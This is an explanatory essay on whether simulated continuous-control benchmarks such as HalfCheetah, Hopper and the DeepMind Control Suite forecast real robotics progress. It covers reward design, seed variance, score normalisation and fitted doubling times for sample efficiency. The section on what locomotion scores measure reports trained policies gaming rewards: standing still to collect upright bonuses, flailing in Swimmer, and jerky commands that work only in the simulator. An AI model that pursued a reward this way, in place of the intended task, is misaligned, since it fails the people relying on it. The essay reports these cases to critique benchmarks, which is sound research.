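# Simulated continuous-control benchmarks as forecasts of robotics progress

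## Simulated control tasks and the forecast built on them

Continuous control means choosing, many times a second, motor commands that can take any value in a range, such as the torque at a robot's knee. Much of the research on it happens in simulation. A researcher sets up a virtual robot and a task, trains a policy (a program, usually a neural network, that chooses the robot's actions based on what it senses), and reports the policy's score and how much practice it needed. Many papers since about 2015 have used the same few tasks, so their results can be compared over time, and progress looks fast. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, found that the practice needed to reach a fixed score halved every 4 to 24 months, depending on the task. Some forecasters treat such results as an early sign of what real robots will soon do.

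### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine is a program that works out how bodies move. It stores the position and velocity of every joint in a scene and advances them by a small time step, over and over. The engine behind most of the tasks described here is MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, sets out the work done in each step. From the joint angles, the engine computes where every body part is and which parts are touching something. From the velocities, it computes the effects of gravity and rotation. It adds the forces from the motors and then solves for the accelerations:

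M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here *a* is the acceleration of the joints, *M* their inertia, *c* the effects of gravity and rotation, τ the force from motors, springs and similar sources, and *f* the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. The simulator uses the accelerations to update the velocities, uses the velocities to update the positions, and then repeats the calculation for the next time step.

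The hard part is computing *f*, because the force between a foot and the floor depends on how the foot is about to move, which in turn depends on the force. The floor can push but not pull, and friction can resist sliding only up to a limit. In the standard formulation, where contacts are perfectly hard, finding forces that meet all these conditions is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. MuJoCo's designers let surfaces give slightly, which turns the calculation into a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. This softening introduces small oddities, such as an object having to rise a tiny bit before it can start to slide. The defence given in the documentation is that real materials deform too, and that hard and soft contact models are both approximations to reality. That's reasonable, but every footfall and grasp in these benchmarks still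 involves an approximation.

*MuJoCo* (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012) presented the engine as a tool for model-based control, in which a controller uses a model of the robot to try out possible movements before committing to one. *An integrated system for real-time Model Predictive Control of humanoid robots* (Erez, Lowrey and colleagues) used it to plan a humanoid's movements as it moved. Such planning requires an enormous number of trial calculations, so speed mattered from the start. Todorov and colleagues reported around 400,000 evaluations of the physics per second for a 3D humanoid on a 12-core machine. That speed also suits policies that learn by trial and error. Google DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free, and released the source code in May 2022. According to MuJoCo's *Overview*, some versions now run large numbers of simulations in parallel on graphics processors.

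### One episode of HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah is one of the most familiar benchmark tasks, and it's simple enough to explain in full. The robot is a flat, two-legged model of a running animal that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down, and can pitch over. Its six motors are at the thighs, shins and feet. The numbers below are the defaults in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the reference page for the current version.

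An episode starts with the body at rest, give or take a little random noise. The policy receives 17 numbers. Eight are positions (the body's height, its pitch and six joint angles) and nine are velocities, including the exact forward speed. The policy does not receive the distance travelled so far. It answers with six numbers between −1 and 1, one for each motor, which set the torques. The engine holds those torques for five physics steps of 0.01 seconds each, and then the policy gets 17 fresh numbers and a reward:

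reward = forward speed in metres per second − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared motor commands)

Suppose the cheetah moves 0.2 metres during those 0.05 seconds, with every motor at half strength. Its speed is 4 metres per second, the penalty for effort is 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and the reward is 3.85. After 1,000 such exchanges the episode stops. If every one of them went the same way, the score would be 3,850, for a run of 200 metres in 50 simulated seconds. The score is really just distance with a small deduction for effort: every metre is worth 20 points, and the deduction can never exceed 600 for the whole episode. (Nothing in the sum concerns how the animal runs, or which way up.)

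A sample is one exchange in which the policy sends a command and receives a reward and a new set of readings. An episode of HalfCheetah is 1,000 samples, so a million samples is 1,000 episodes, or nearly 14 hours of simulated running.

HalfCheetah episodes never end early, even if the robot lands on its back, but episodes in other tasks can. In the original version of Walker, which uses a two-legged robot, an episode ends when the body drops too low or tips too far. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) call this kind of ending termination and distinguish it from truncation, when time runs out. The difference affects what a policy learns. In their example of a racing car, if the episode terminates at the finish line, the best policy may be one that would crash just past it, since no reward or penalty can follow. If the episode truncates there instead, the learning algorithm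 has to estimate what would have come next, so it favours a policy that could keep the car going.

### The task families

In 2015 Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, showed that one algorithm with the same settings throughout could solve more than 20 simulated physics tasks. But the field lacked an agreed set of tasks for comparing algorithms. Video-game researchers had a collection of Atari games, but methods that choose among a handful of joystick moves don't carry over easily to setting six torques that can each take any value. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, introduced rllab, a collection of 31 continuous-control tasks: five classic balancing and swinging problems, seven locomotion tasks (including HalfCheetah), 15 variants of the classic problems with missing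 velocity readings, noisy and delayed signals or changing physics, and four tasks that combined movement with finding food or getting through a maze.

Their results give a sense of where things stood. On HalfCheetah, random commands scored about −91 and the best of eight algorithms averaged 2,149 over the whole of its training. In the mazes no algorithm scored above zero. (Their HalfCheetah had a smaller effort penalty and 20 readings where the current one has 17, so old and new scores aren't strictly comparable.)

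OpenAI adapted a few of the rllab tasks for Gym, a free toolkit that gave every task the same programming interface. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) wanted users to report how long learning took as well as the final score, because anyone can raise a final score by spending more on computing, and the comparison is then between budgets rather than algorithms. Gymnasium, the maintained successor described by Towers and colleagues, has eleven MuJoCo tasks.

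The DeepMind Control Suite has many of the same tasks as Gym but scores them more uniformly. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) gives nearly every task a reward between 0 and 1 per step and a fixed length of 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000 and researchers can average them across tasks. In the suite's cheetah task, the reward per step is one tenth of the cheetah's speed in metres per second, so a cheetah that runs steadily at 5 metres per second scores 500, compared with close to 5,000 in Gym. The suite's reward stops rising at 10 metres per second, while Gym's has no cap. Researchers also use a harder, pixel-based form of the suite, in which the policy receives only camera images instead of the exact joint positions and speeds provided in the state-based form.

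Tassa and colleagues ran a variety of learning algorithms on every candidate task for their benchmark, partly to catch faults in the physics that a policy could exploit. They put the tasks that at least one algorithm could solve into the benchmark and the rest into a separate set of extras. The benchmark therefore began as a list of tasks that simulated robots could already learn, and later gains on it are mostly in how reliably and quickly they learn them.

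Manipulation suites have simulated robot arms that pick up, push, open and insert things. Meta-World has 50 such tasks. Unlike the Control Suite, which has a few manipulation tasks of its own, the dedicated suites usually report a success rate. Robotics Center's *MuJoCo*, a guide to the engine, lists Meta-World, robosuite and LIBERO as suites that do. If the arm opens a drawer in 43 of 50 attempts, the score is 86%. An attempt that leaves the drawer half open counts as a failure, the same as one in which the arm never touches it.

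### Two ways to train a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The network starts with arbitrary settings, so at first the cheetah just twitches. Some twitches happen to move it forward and earn a little more reward. REINFORCE, the simplest method that Duan and colleagues tested, runs a batch of episodes with some randomness in the commands, adds up the reward that followed each command, and adjusts the network so that commands with better-than-usual results become more likely. It then discards the batch and collects another. The method of Lillicrap and colleagues stores old experience and uses it to train a second network, which predicts how much reward a command will lead to. The policy then shifts towards commands with higher predictions. This is called off-policy learning, and it can use each sample many times. Both methods learn only from the reward, and a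 policy can get stuck on a poor way of earning it. Duan and colleagues saw policies trained with REINFORCE leap forward and fall over, which earns a lot of reward for a moment but less over the whole episode than a steady walk would.

Learning from demonstrations needs no reward. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and actions at each moment. The network then learns to produce the recorded action when given the matching readings, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. This avoids the long period of useless random movement, and it suits tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward, such as folding a shirt. But somebody has to give the demonstrations, and a policy that only copies isn't directly trained to do better than the person it copied. Imitation combines well with trial and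 error. Dorner suggests that imitation could supply a decent starting policy, which trial and error would then improve. Sample counts from the two approaches aren't equivalent, though, because a thousand samples of a person doing the job properly contain far more useful information than a thousand samples of random movement.

### The forecast as a chain of claims

To get from a rising curve on tasks like HalfCheetah to a prediction about robots at work, a forecaster needs four things to be true:

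1. The score measures skill. A policy with a higher score, or one that reached the same score with less practice, comes from a method that really is better at controlling bodies.
2. The trend will continue. Whatever drove the past improvement will go on driving it for as long as the forecast runs.
3. Simulated skill carries over to real robots, with their worn gears, delayed signals and imperfect sensors.
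4. Skill on robots leads to paid work. A machine that can do a task in a laboratory can also do it in a factory or a home, reliably and cheaply enough that somebody will pay for it.

The forecast depends on all four claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. The claims also have to hold strongly enough. If simulated methods improve tenfold and real robots improve by a fifth as a result, some simulated skill has carried over, but a forecaster who extended the simulated curve would still be badly wrong. Useful robots could still be close even if one of the claims is false, because they might arrive by a route that has little to do with these benchmarks. In that case, the curve would have been poor evidence about the date.

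The record of samples looks like a better basis for a forecast than the record of scores, because samples are much harder to collect on a physical robot than in simulation. A million samples of HalfCheetah take five million physics steps. At the speed that Todorov and colleagues reported in 2012 for a more complicated body, the physics would take about 13 seconds, though updating the network takes longer. A physical robot would need the full 14 hours of running, plus time to pick it up after each fall and repair it. It can't run faster than real time, and running a hundred copies means buying a hundred robots. Dorner calls such systems "fragile, slow or costly". Training on hardware is out of the question for almost everyone if a method needs a hundred million samples, but takes only an afternoon if it needs ten thousand. Dorner therefore wrote that, if the trends held, training in the real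 world "could become feasible", while warning that the trends came from noisy data over a short period.

That argument assumes that the policy is learned on the physical robot. Dorner points out that better simulators, and better ways of transferring what a policy learned in them, would reduce the need for sample-efficient methods. If a policy can train in simulation and then run on the robot, a developer can use billions of samples, and success depends on how closely the simulator matches the robot. Dorner's study did not measure progress in simulator accuracy.

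## What a locomotion score measures and where it misleads

A locomotion score measures whatever earns reward, which on HalfCheetah is forward speed less a small charge for effort. Several other tasks add a bonus for staying upright, which changes what the total means. Hopper is a simple example: a one-legged robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, and motors at the three joints between them. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the reference page for the task, gives this formula:

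reward = 1 (while upright) + forward speed in metres per second − 0.001 × (sum of the three squared motor commands)

The robot counts as upright while its torso is more than 0.7 metres above the ground and leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 time steps, which is eight simulated seconds. The penalty for effort is at most 3 points per episode, so it has little effect on the score.

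### Two hoppers with 1,000 points each

A policy that balances on the spot and earns 1 point per sample for 1,000 samples scores about 1,000. A policy that launches the robot forward at 3 metres per second and crashes after 250 samples also scores about 1,000, because it earns 4 points per sample. The score alone doesn't distinguish a robot that can balance but not travel from one that travels but soon falls.

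Ratios of scores are no more informative. A policy that hops at 2 metres per second for the full eight seconds scores 3,000. To double that, it would have to hop at 5 metres per second, two and a half times as fast. HalfCheetah has no bonus, so doubling the score there means roughly doubling the speed, but there's no reason to think running twice as fast takes exactly twice the skill.

Some trained policies do stand still and collect the bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports this on Hopper with DDPG, the off-policy method of Lillicrap and colleagues. The bonus is larger on Humanoid. It is 5 points per timestep in the version tested in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018), so a humanoid that stands still for a whole episode scores nearly 5,000. Other researchers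 had measured how many episodes a method needed to reach a score of 2,500 or 5,280 on this task. Mania and colleagues considered both thresholds weak tests of locomotion and used 6,000 instead.

On tasks where a fall ends the episode, the score can measure little more than how long the robot stays up. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes the total reward in such cases as almost a linear function of episode length. Scores can also mislead when no bonus is involved. In Swimmer, which simulates a jointed robot in fluid, Henderson and colleagues found that the robot can score about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve rises and levels off as if the robot had learned to swim, so only a video reveals the failure.

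### How little it takes to score well

By 2017 many researchers believed that movements like running needed a multi-layer neural network. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried a linear policy instead, in which each motor command is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. For HalfCheetah that means 102 weights and six constants. They compared its scores with published ones for neural networks trained by TRPO, a method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The linear policy scored 3,651 on Hopper against 3,668 for the network, and 6,440 on Humanoid against 6,482. On Swimmer it scored 366 against 131. (That 131 looks a lot like the flailing score.)

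The walker walked well from its usual starting pose, but when Rajeswaran and colleagues gave it a small shove, it fell over and couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn. The researchers attributed both failures to the design of the tasks. Every episode starts from nearly the same pose and ends if the robot falls, so a policy needs only one repeating cycle of movement. When they started some episodes with the robot lying on the ground and adjusted the rewards to suit, slightly richer policies learned to get up and carry on.

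Mania and colleagues kept the linear policy and simplified the training too. Their method makes a small random change to all the weights and runs an episode, makes the opposite change and runs another, and shifts the weights towards whichever did better. It does this for many random directions at each update. They set the results against SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for keeping its commands varied. After two million samples on Hopper, random search had reached 3,306 and SAC about 3,000. After five million on Walker it was 4,205 against about 3,500. But on HalfCheetah, after ten million, SAC had about 11,500 and random search 5,024, so the simple method kept up on some tasks and was far behind on another. The comparison was also a bit generous to random search, because Mania and colleagues tuned its settings on the same three runs that they reported.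 (They took SAC's figures from published graphs, which adds some error.)

Random search also found Humanoid policies that averaged over 11,500, the highest reward in the literature at the time. Over a hundred runs, some policies made the humanoid hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl. These gaits are all legitimate ways to earn reward, but nobody would want a warehouse robot to move like that.

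Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and took away the sensor readings. Their policy moves each joint back and forth along a sine wave:

desired joint angle = amplitude × sin(phase) + offset

Each joint follows a sine wave whose phase advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and each joint can be ahead of or behind the others. An optimiser picks these roughly a dozen numbers by trying them out over whole episodes. The robot's state doesn't affect the pattern, although a standard low-level controller still measures the joints to follow it. After a million samples on HalfCheetah, the sine waves scored 2,400, PPO (a simpler successor to TRPO) scored 1,770, and SAC scored 10,538. On Swimmer, the sine waves had the highest score, 356.

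Raffin and colleagues then tried both approaches on a cat-sized four-legged robot with springs in its joints, training in simulation for forward distance alone. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55 for the sine waves, but on the real robot it reached only 0.04 against their 0.36. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but that the real motors couldn't follow usefully. The test was harsh because they left out the usual aids to transfer, such as varying the simulator's physics during training, but it shows how a policy can raise its score in ways that are useless outside the simulator.

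### Seeds, code and versions

A score also depends on chance. Each training run begins with a seed, a number that determines its random choices, including the network's starting weights and exploratory actions. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test gave a probability of less than 1 in 600 that such a gap would arise by chance. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. Still, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018).

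A score depends on the code as much as on the seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings for two million samples. On HalfCheetah they scored 1,939, 834 and 205. The one that scored 205 came first on Hopper, with 2,828. Settings that papers often left unexplained had large effects too. PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one, which means that the cheetah was running backwards or thrashing on the spot. The problem has persisted. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five popular implementations of PPO on 56 game environments. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in under 15%.

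The tasks have also changed while keeping the same names. HalfCheetah, for example, is now at version 5. According to the Farama Foundation, version 1 raised the time limit for the robot tasks to 1,000 time steps, and a longer episode gives a higher score for the same running. Version 5 of Hopper fixed a bug that gave the robot its upright bonus even when it had fallen. With the default settings, the bug added only one point per fall, because the episode ends when the robot falls. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warns of a worse fault. MuJoCo 2.0, used with the versions of Gym then available, set the contact-force readings to zero, so results weren't comparable with earlier ones. Users can also change the tasks deliberately. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* explains how to adjust the penalty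 for effort, the length of a time step and the height at which a robot counts as fallen.

The Hopper tasks in Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite look alike, but the Control Suite's has an extra joint, a reward between 0 and 1, and no early ending after a fall. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained SAC and two model-based methods (which learn to predict the robot's movements) on both versions, with 30 seeds each. The model-based methods matched or beat SAC on Gym's Hopper. On the Control Suite's, they earned no reward, while SAC did poorly but earned some. The researchers suspected that the early ending explained the difference, so they switched it off in Gym. One model-based method got worse, but the other and SAC barely changed, so the early ending wasn't the main explanation. A later model-based method, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper,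 so the problem isn't common to all model-based methods either. The ranking of methods can change between two simulated hoppers, so a forecaster should be careful about assuming that it holds for a real robot.

### Putting tasks on one scale

Researchers want a single number for a method, not a list of tasks, and the obvious thing is to average. These are the scores that Raffin and colleagues got after a million samples, averaged over ten seeds. (PPO has identical entries for Hopper and Walker, which may be a copying error.)

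| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Random search | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 |
| Plain average | 4,505 | 1,307 | 2,672 | 1,337 | 1,348 |

DDPG ranks second by plain average, well ahead of third, even though it is last on Ant, Hopper and Swimmer (on Hopper by a single point). HalfCheetah supplies 84% of its total because HalfCheetah scores reach five figures, while Swimmer scores stay below 400.

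The usual fix is to normalise, which means rescaling each task so that 0 and 1 have a fixed meaning:

normalised score = (score − random policy's score) ÷ (reference score − random policy's score)

Researchers normalize Control Suite scores by dividing them by the maximum of 1,000. Gym tasks have no such maximum. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the limits too difficult to work out and used the lowest and highest scores from their own experiments. Most other papers use the score of an existing method, but they choose different ones. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) uses TD3, an improved version of DDPG. *FlashSAC* (2026) uses TD7's score after five million samples. *ProDVI* (2026) uses two references, enlarged versions of TD3 and SAC. On Ant, it lists scores of about −1 for a random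 policy, 3,908 for the enlarged TD3 and 5,979 for the enlarged SAC. A new method that scored 5,000 would get 1.28 on the TD3 scale and 0.84 on the SAC scale, so whether it looked like an advance would depend on the reference.

Luck can still affect normalised scores, and a single freak result can still inflate their average. To address this, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed the interquartile mean, which works with a handful of runs. It pools the normalised scores from every run on every task, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

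Say a researcher trains a method four times on each of two tasks and gets these normalised scores:

- Task A: 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7
- Task B: 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 4.0

The ordinary mean of 1.05 makes the method look better than the reference, although seven of the eight runs scored below the reference. The interquartile mean excludes the two lowest scores (0.2 and 0.5) and the two highest (0.9 and 4.0). The remaining four, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, average 0.70.

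The researcher uses a bootstrap to estimate how far luck could have moved that 0.70. She draws four scores at random from task A's four, allowing repeats, and does the same for task B. One draw might give 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, with an interquartile mean of 0.65. A computer repeats this thousands of times, and the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting means is the confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals are reliable from about ten runs per task, but too narrow with three.

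Agarwal and colleagues also applied their statistical methods to published results for nine algorithms on six Control Suite tasks. Papers had claimed that eight of the nine improved on at least one of the others. Most of the eight didn't consistently rank above the algorithms they were supposed to have beaten, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The team concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious.

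### Reporting since 2021

This remedy, the bootstrapped interquartile mean, has become one of the most popular measures of uncertainty in the field, according to Tanaka and Mahmood. They complain that people now mistake it for a measure of reliability. The interval shows how precisely the researcher knows the average, and it narrows as runs accumulate even though the spread between good and bad runs does not. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one of them, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed. The interquartile mean for that task alone would leave out 25 of the 30 failures, because it drops the bottom quarter of runs. For someone who wants to train a policy on an expensive robot, a 30% chance of failure is probably the most important fact about the method.

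Some papers still use only a few runs per task, including *ProDVI* (August 2026), which uses five. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and examined how the 95% interval would have changed with fewer. The interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three, and ±22% with five. Three seeds were too few to tell which method was better. These figures come from *CRAX*'s own tasks and methods, but if Gym tasks are similar, a claimed gain of 10% from five runs is weak evidence.

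### Reading a rise in the score

The case for these benchmarks is that the field had nothing better that was nearly as quick and easy to run. Towers and colleagues defend Gymnasium by arguing that a standard platform makes experiments easier to run and reproduce. Rajeswaran and colleagues criticize the Gym tasks but credit them with having "accelerated research and enabled objective comparisons". Raffin and colleagues could train SAC on HalfCheetah for a million samples in half an hour on one graphics processor, and their sine waves in two minutes. The critics also relied on this speed and ease, because nobody could have run a hundred seeds, or compared three versions of the same code, on physical robots in 2018.

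Noise is also a much smaller problem for large differences than for small ones. In the table above, SAC's HalfCheetah score is six times PPO's, and both standard errors are under 300 points. More seeds won't eliminate that gap. So a forecaster can reasonably doubt that this year's method beat last year's by a few per cent and still accept that methods have improved a great deal over a decade.

How much scores have improved depends on the task. In 2018, Mania and colleagues' random search reached 2,345 on HalfCheetah and 3,047 on Hopper with a million samples. In 2026, with the same number of samples, *ProDVI*'s enlarged SAC scored about six times as high on HalfCheetah, at 14,824, but slightly lower on Hopper, at 2,926. The comparison is inexact because the task versions differ, the 2018 figures are the best scores reached during training, and the enlarged SAC is a baseline rather than the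 best method of its year.

HalfCheetah scores have risen because newer methods are far better at making the simulated robot run fast. A score of 14,824 means the robot covered more than 740 metres in 50 seconds, or nearly 15 metres per second. The Control Suite gives no extra reward for speeds above 10 metres per second, so roughly a third of that score would not have counted there. None of the increase required the robot to turn, stop, carry anything or get up after a fall.

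## Measuring sample efficiency and fitting a doubling time

Counting samples avoids the problem with comparing scores as ratios. A method that reaches 4,000 points on HalfCheetah after half a million samples is twice as sample-efficient as one that needs a million. Dorner measured progress this way and knew of no earlier systematic study of the subject.

### Holding the score fixed

The measure is a simple fraction:

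sample efficiency (on a task, at a score) = 1 ÷ samples the algorithm needs to reach that score on that task

If one method first reaches 2,000 points on HalfCheetah after 500,000 samples and another after 125,000, the second is four times as sample-efficient at that score on that task. The ranking could reverse at 6,000 points, because some methods learn quickly and then stall.

The alternative is to fix the number of samples and compare scores, but then we again have to decide what a doubled score means. Comparing published scores without fixing the number of samples is worse, because researchers have been giving their systems more and more practice. Dorner shows this with Atari, a set of 57 old video games. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames of play per game to 90 billion. The best median score across the games, measured relative to a human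 tester, doubled about every 12 months overall, but about every 23 months among results that stuck to 200 million frames. So roughly half of the apparent progress came from extra practice, though both trends rest on few data points.

Dorner took the idea of a fixed target from research on the computation needed to train neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation it takes to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The classifier had to include the correct label in its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from open-source code. For each, they multiplied the number of operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes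 needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

They also split the reduction in computation into fewer passes through the data and less arithmetic per pass. AlexNet took 90 passes, while EfficientNet took four and did half as much arithmetic in each. GoogLeNet, from 2014, cut the passes by a factor of 11, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic, so total computation fell only by a factor of 4.3. A method can therefore use less data by doing more computation. Dorner's measure ignores computation, so a method that halves the samples and uses ten times the arithmetic counts as twice as efficient. This makes sense if time on a robot is the scarce resource, but much less sense otherwise.

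Small choices greatly changed the reported efficiency gain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown note that they would have reported a 30-fold gain if training had stopped there. They also smoothed the later networks' learning-rate decay, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

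### From published curves to a trend

Hernandez and Brown trained the networks themselves. Dorner instead used learning curves from published papers, because replicating results in this field is laborious. A learning curve plots a method's score against the number of samples it has used so far.

Dorner started with papers already known to him or her, then checked the top 30 Google Scholar results among papers citing each benchmark, with separate searches for work since 2019 and since 2020. Dorner then followed up the results those papers cited until nothing new turned up. This produced about 20 methods for the state-based Gym tasks and a dozen for the pixel-based Control Suite. Dorner left out some work because of its graphs, including results from Rajeswaran and colleagues, because their horizontal axis counts "iterations" and Dorner couldn't tell how many samples an iteration was.

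For each curve, Dorner noted the number of samples at which it first reached the chosen score, and dated the result by the first public version of its paper. The record at each date is the fewest samples any method had needed by then. A paper that doesn't improve on the record still adds a point at the old value, so a long stretch without improvement flattens the trend.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the record. If the record halves every T months, then

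log₂(record) = constant − (months elapsed ÷ T)

so the slope of the line is −1/T, and T is the doubling time of sample efficiency.

### A small fit by hand

The five invented papers below all report the number of samples needed to reach the same score on the same task. Dividing the record by 100,000 keeps the logarithms small and doesn't affect the slope.

| Month | Samples needed | Record so far | log₂(record ÷ 100,000) |
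|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 3 |
| 12 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 2 |
| 18 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 2 |
| 24 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

The average month is 12 and the average logarithm is 2. Multiplying the month's distance from 12 by the logarithm's distance from 2 in each row gives −12, −6, 0, 0 and −24, which add up to −42. The squared distances of the months from 12 add up to 360. The slope is −42 ÷ 360, or about −0.117 per month, and the doubling time is 360 ÷ 42, or 8.6 months.

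Dorner compared this way of fitting with two others, one of which uses only the papers that set a record. Here those are the papers at months 0, 12 and 24, which give a doubling time of 8.0 months. If two more papers then appear at months 30 and 36 and neither beats the record, this estimate doesn't change, while the estimate from every paper rises to 9.9 months. Dorner preferred to use every paper for that reason, and because it makes the line less sensitive to a single outlier. The drawback is that the estimate then depends on when people publish results that don't beat the record.

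The other alternative treats the record as a staircase, flat between improvements, and fits the line to all of it. The analyst has to choose where the last step ends, and the choice changes the doubling time. In the invented example, stopping at month 36 gives a doubling time of 9.0 months and stopping at month 48 gives 11.6. Stopping at month 24 gives 16, because the final improvement has only just happened and has no weight in the fit.

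In Dorner's real data, the choice of which points to fit usually matters less than the choice of task and score. The worst case is an Atari threshold set by C51, a method from 2017, where the record changed only once in three years. Fitting every paper gives a doubling time of 17.8 months, while fitting only the record-setters gives 1.2 months. Fitting the staircase gives 25.6 months if it ends in November 2019 and 42.6 months if it ends in August 2020. Anyone who saw only the 1.2-month figure would wrongly conclude that progress was very fast during a period when there was almost none.

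### The doubling times

These are Dorner's estimates for the state-based Gym tasks, in months. The number after each task is the score a method had to reach.

| Task and score | Every paper | Record-setters only | Staircase to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid 2,000 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid 6,000 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2,000 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| HalfCheetah 6,000 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
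| Walker 1,000 | 14.6 | 12.1 | 11.8 |
| Walker 3,000 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| Ant 1,000 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Ant 3,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Hopper 1,000 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Hopper 3,000 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

For comparison, OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, cites doubling times of two years for transistor density and ten months for DNA sequencing. In the first column, five of the ten Gym doubling times are under ten months, and none is over two years.

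The range of doubling times leads to very different five-year forecasts. Sample efficiency rises almost 5,800-fold if it doubles every 4.8 months, but less than sixfold if it doubles every 24 months. Dorner's average doubling time for the state-based tasks is 11 months, but averaging the growth rates instead of the doubling times gives about nine.

On all five robots, the doubling time is shorter for the higher score, and on Hopper the two doubling times differ by a factor of three. A policy can score 1,000 on Hopper by balancing on the spot, so perhaps early methods needed fairly few samples to reach that score, which left less room for improvement. That explanation can't hold generally, because Atari mostly shows the reverse pattern. Dorner used the scores of earlier methods as thresholds there, and the doubling time was 10 or 11 months for the scores of the two earliest methods, and 15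 and 18 months for those of two later, stronger methods.

The pixel-based tasks have the fastest trends. Ten of the twelve combinations of task and score have doubling times between 3.7 and 4.5 months. The exceptions are the two higher scores on Cheetah Run, at 8.5 and 9.2 months. Dorner trusts these figures less than the others because the Control Suite dates only from 2018, so the record covers less than three years. Hernandez and Brown also report some very short doubling times over short periods. Their doubling time for image recognition, measured over seven years, is 16 months. For the video game Dota 2 it is 25 days, but that figure comes from a single research group retraining its own system two months later, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing it with the others.

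Fast trends also reach a limit sooner. If the trend for scoring 400 on Walker Walk continued unchanged, a single sample would be enough within six and a half years of the study. One sample is roughly a twentieth of a second of experience, too little for any policy to learn to walk. Dorner concluded that the exponential trend "has to break down rather soon", at least on tasks that already need few samples, but the fit doesn't show when.

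Dorner gives one number per fit, without an error bar. The uncertainty in such estimates can be wide. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated that effective computing power for image recognition doubles about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. Estimates from records based on ten or twenty learning curves are unlikely to be much more precise.

### Why samples should matter for robots

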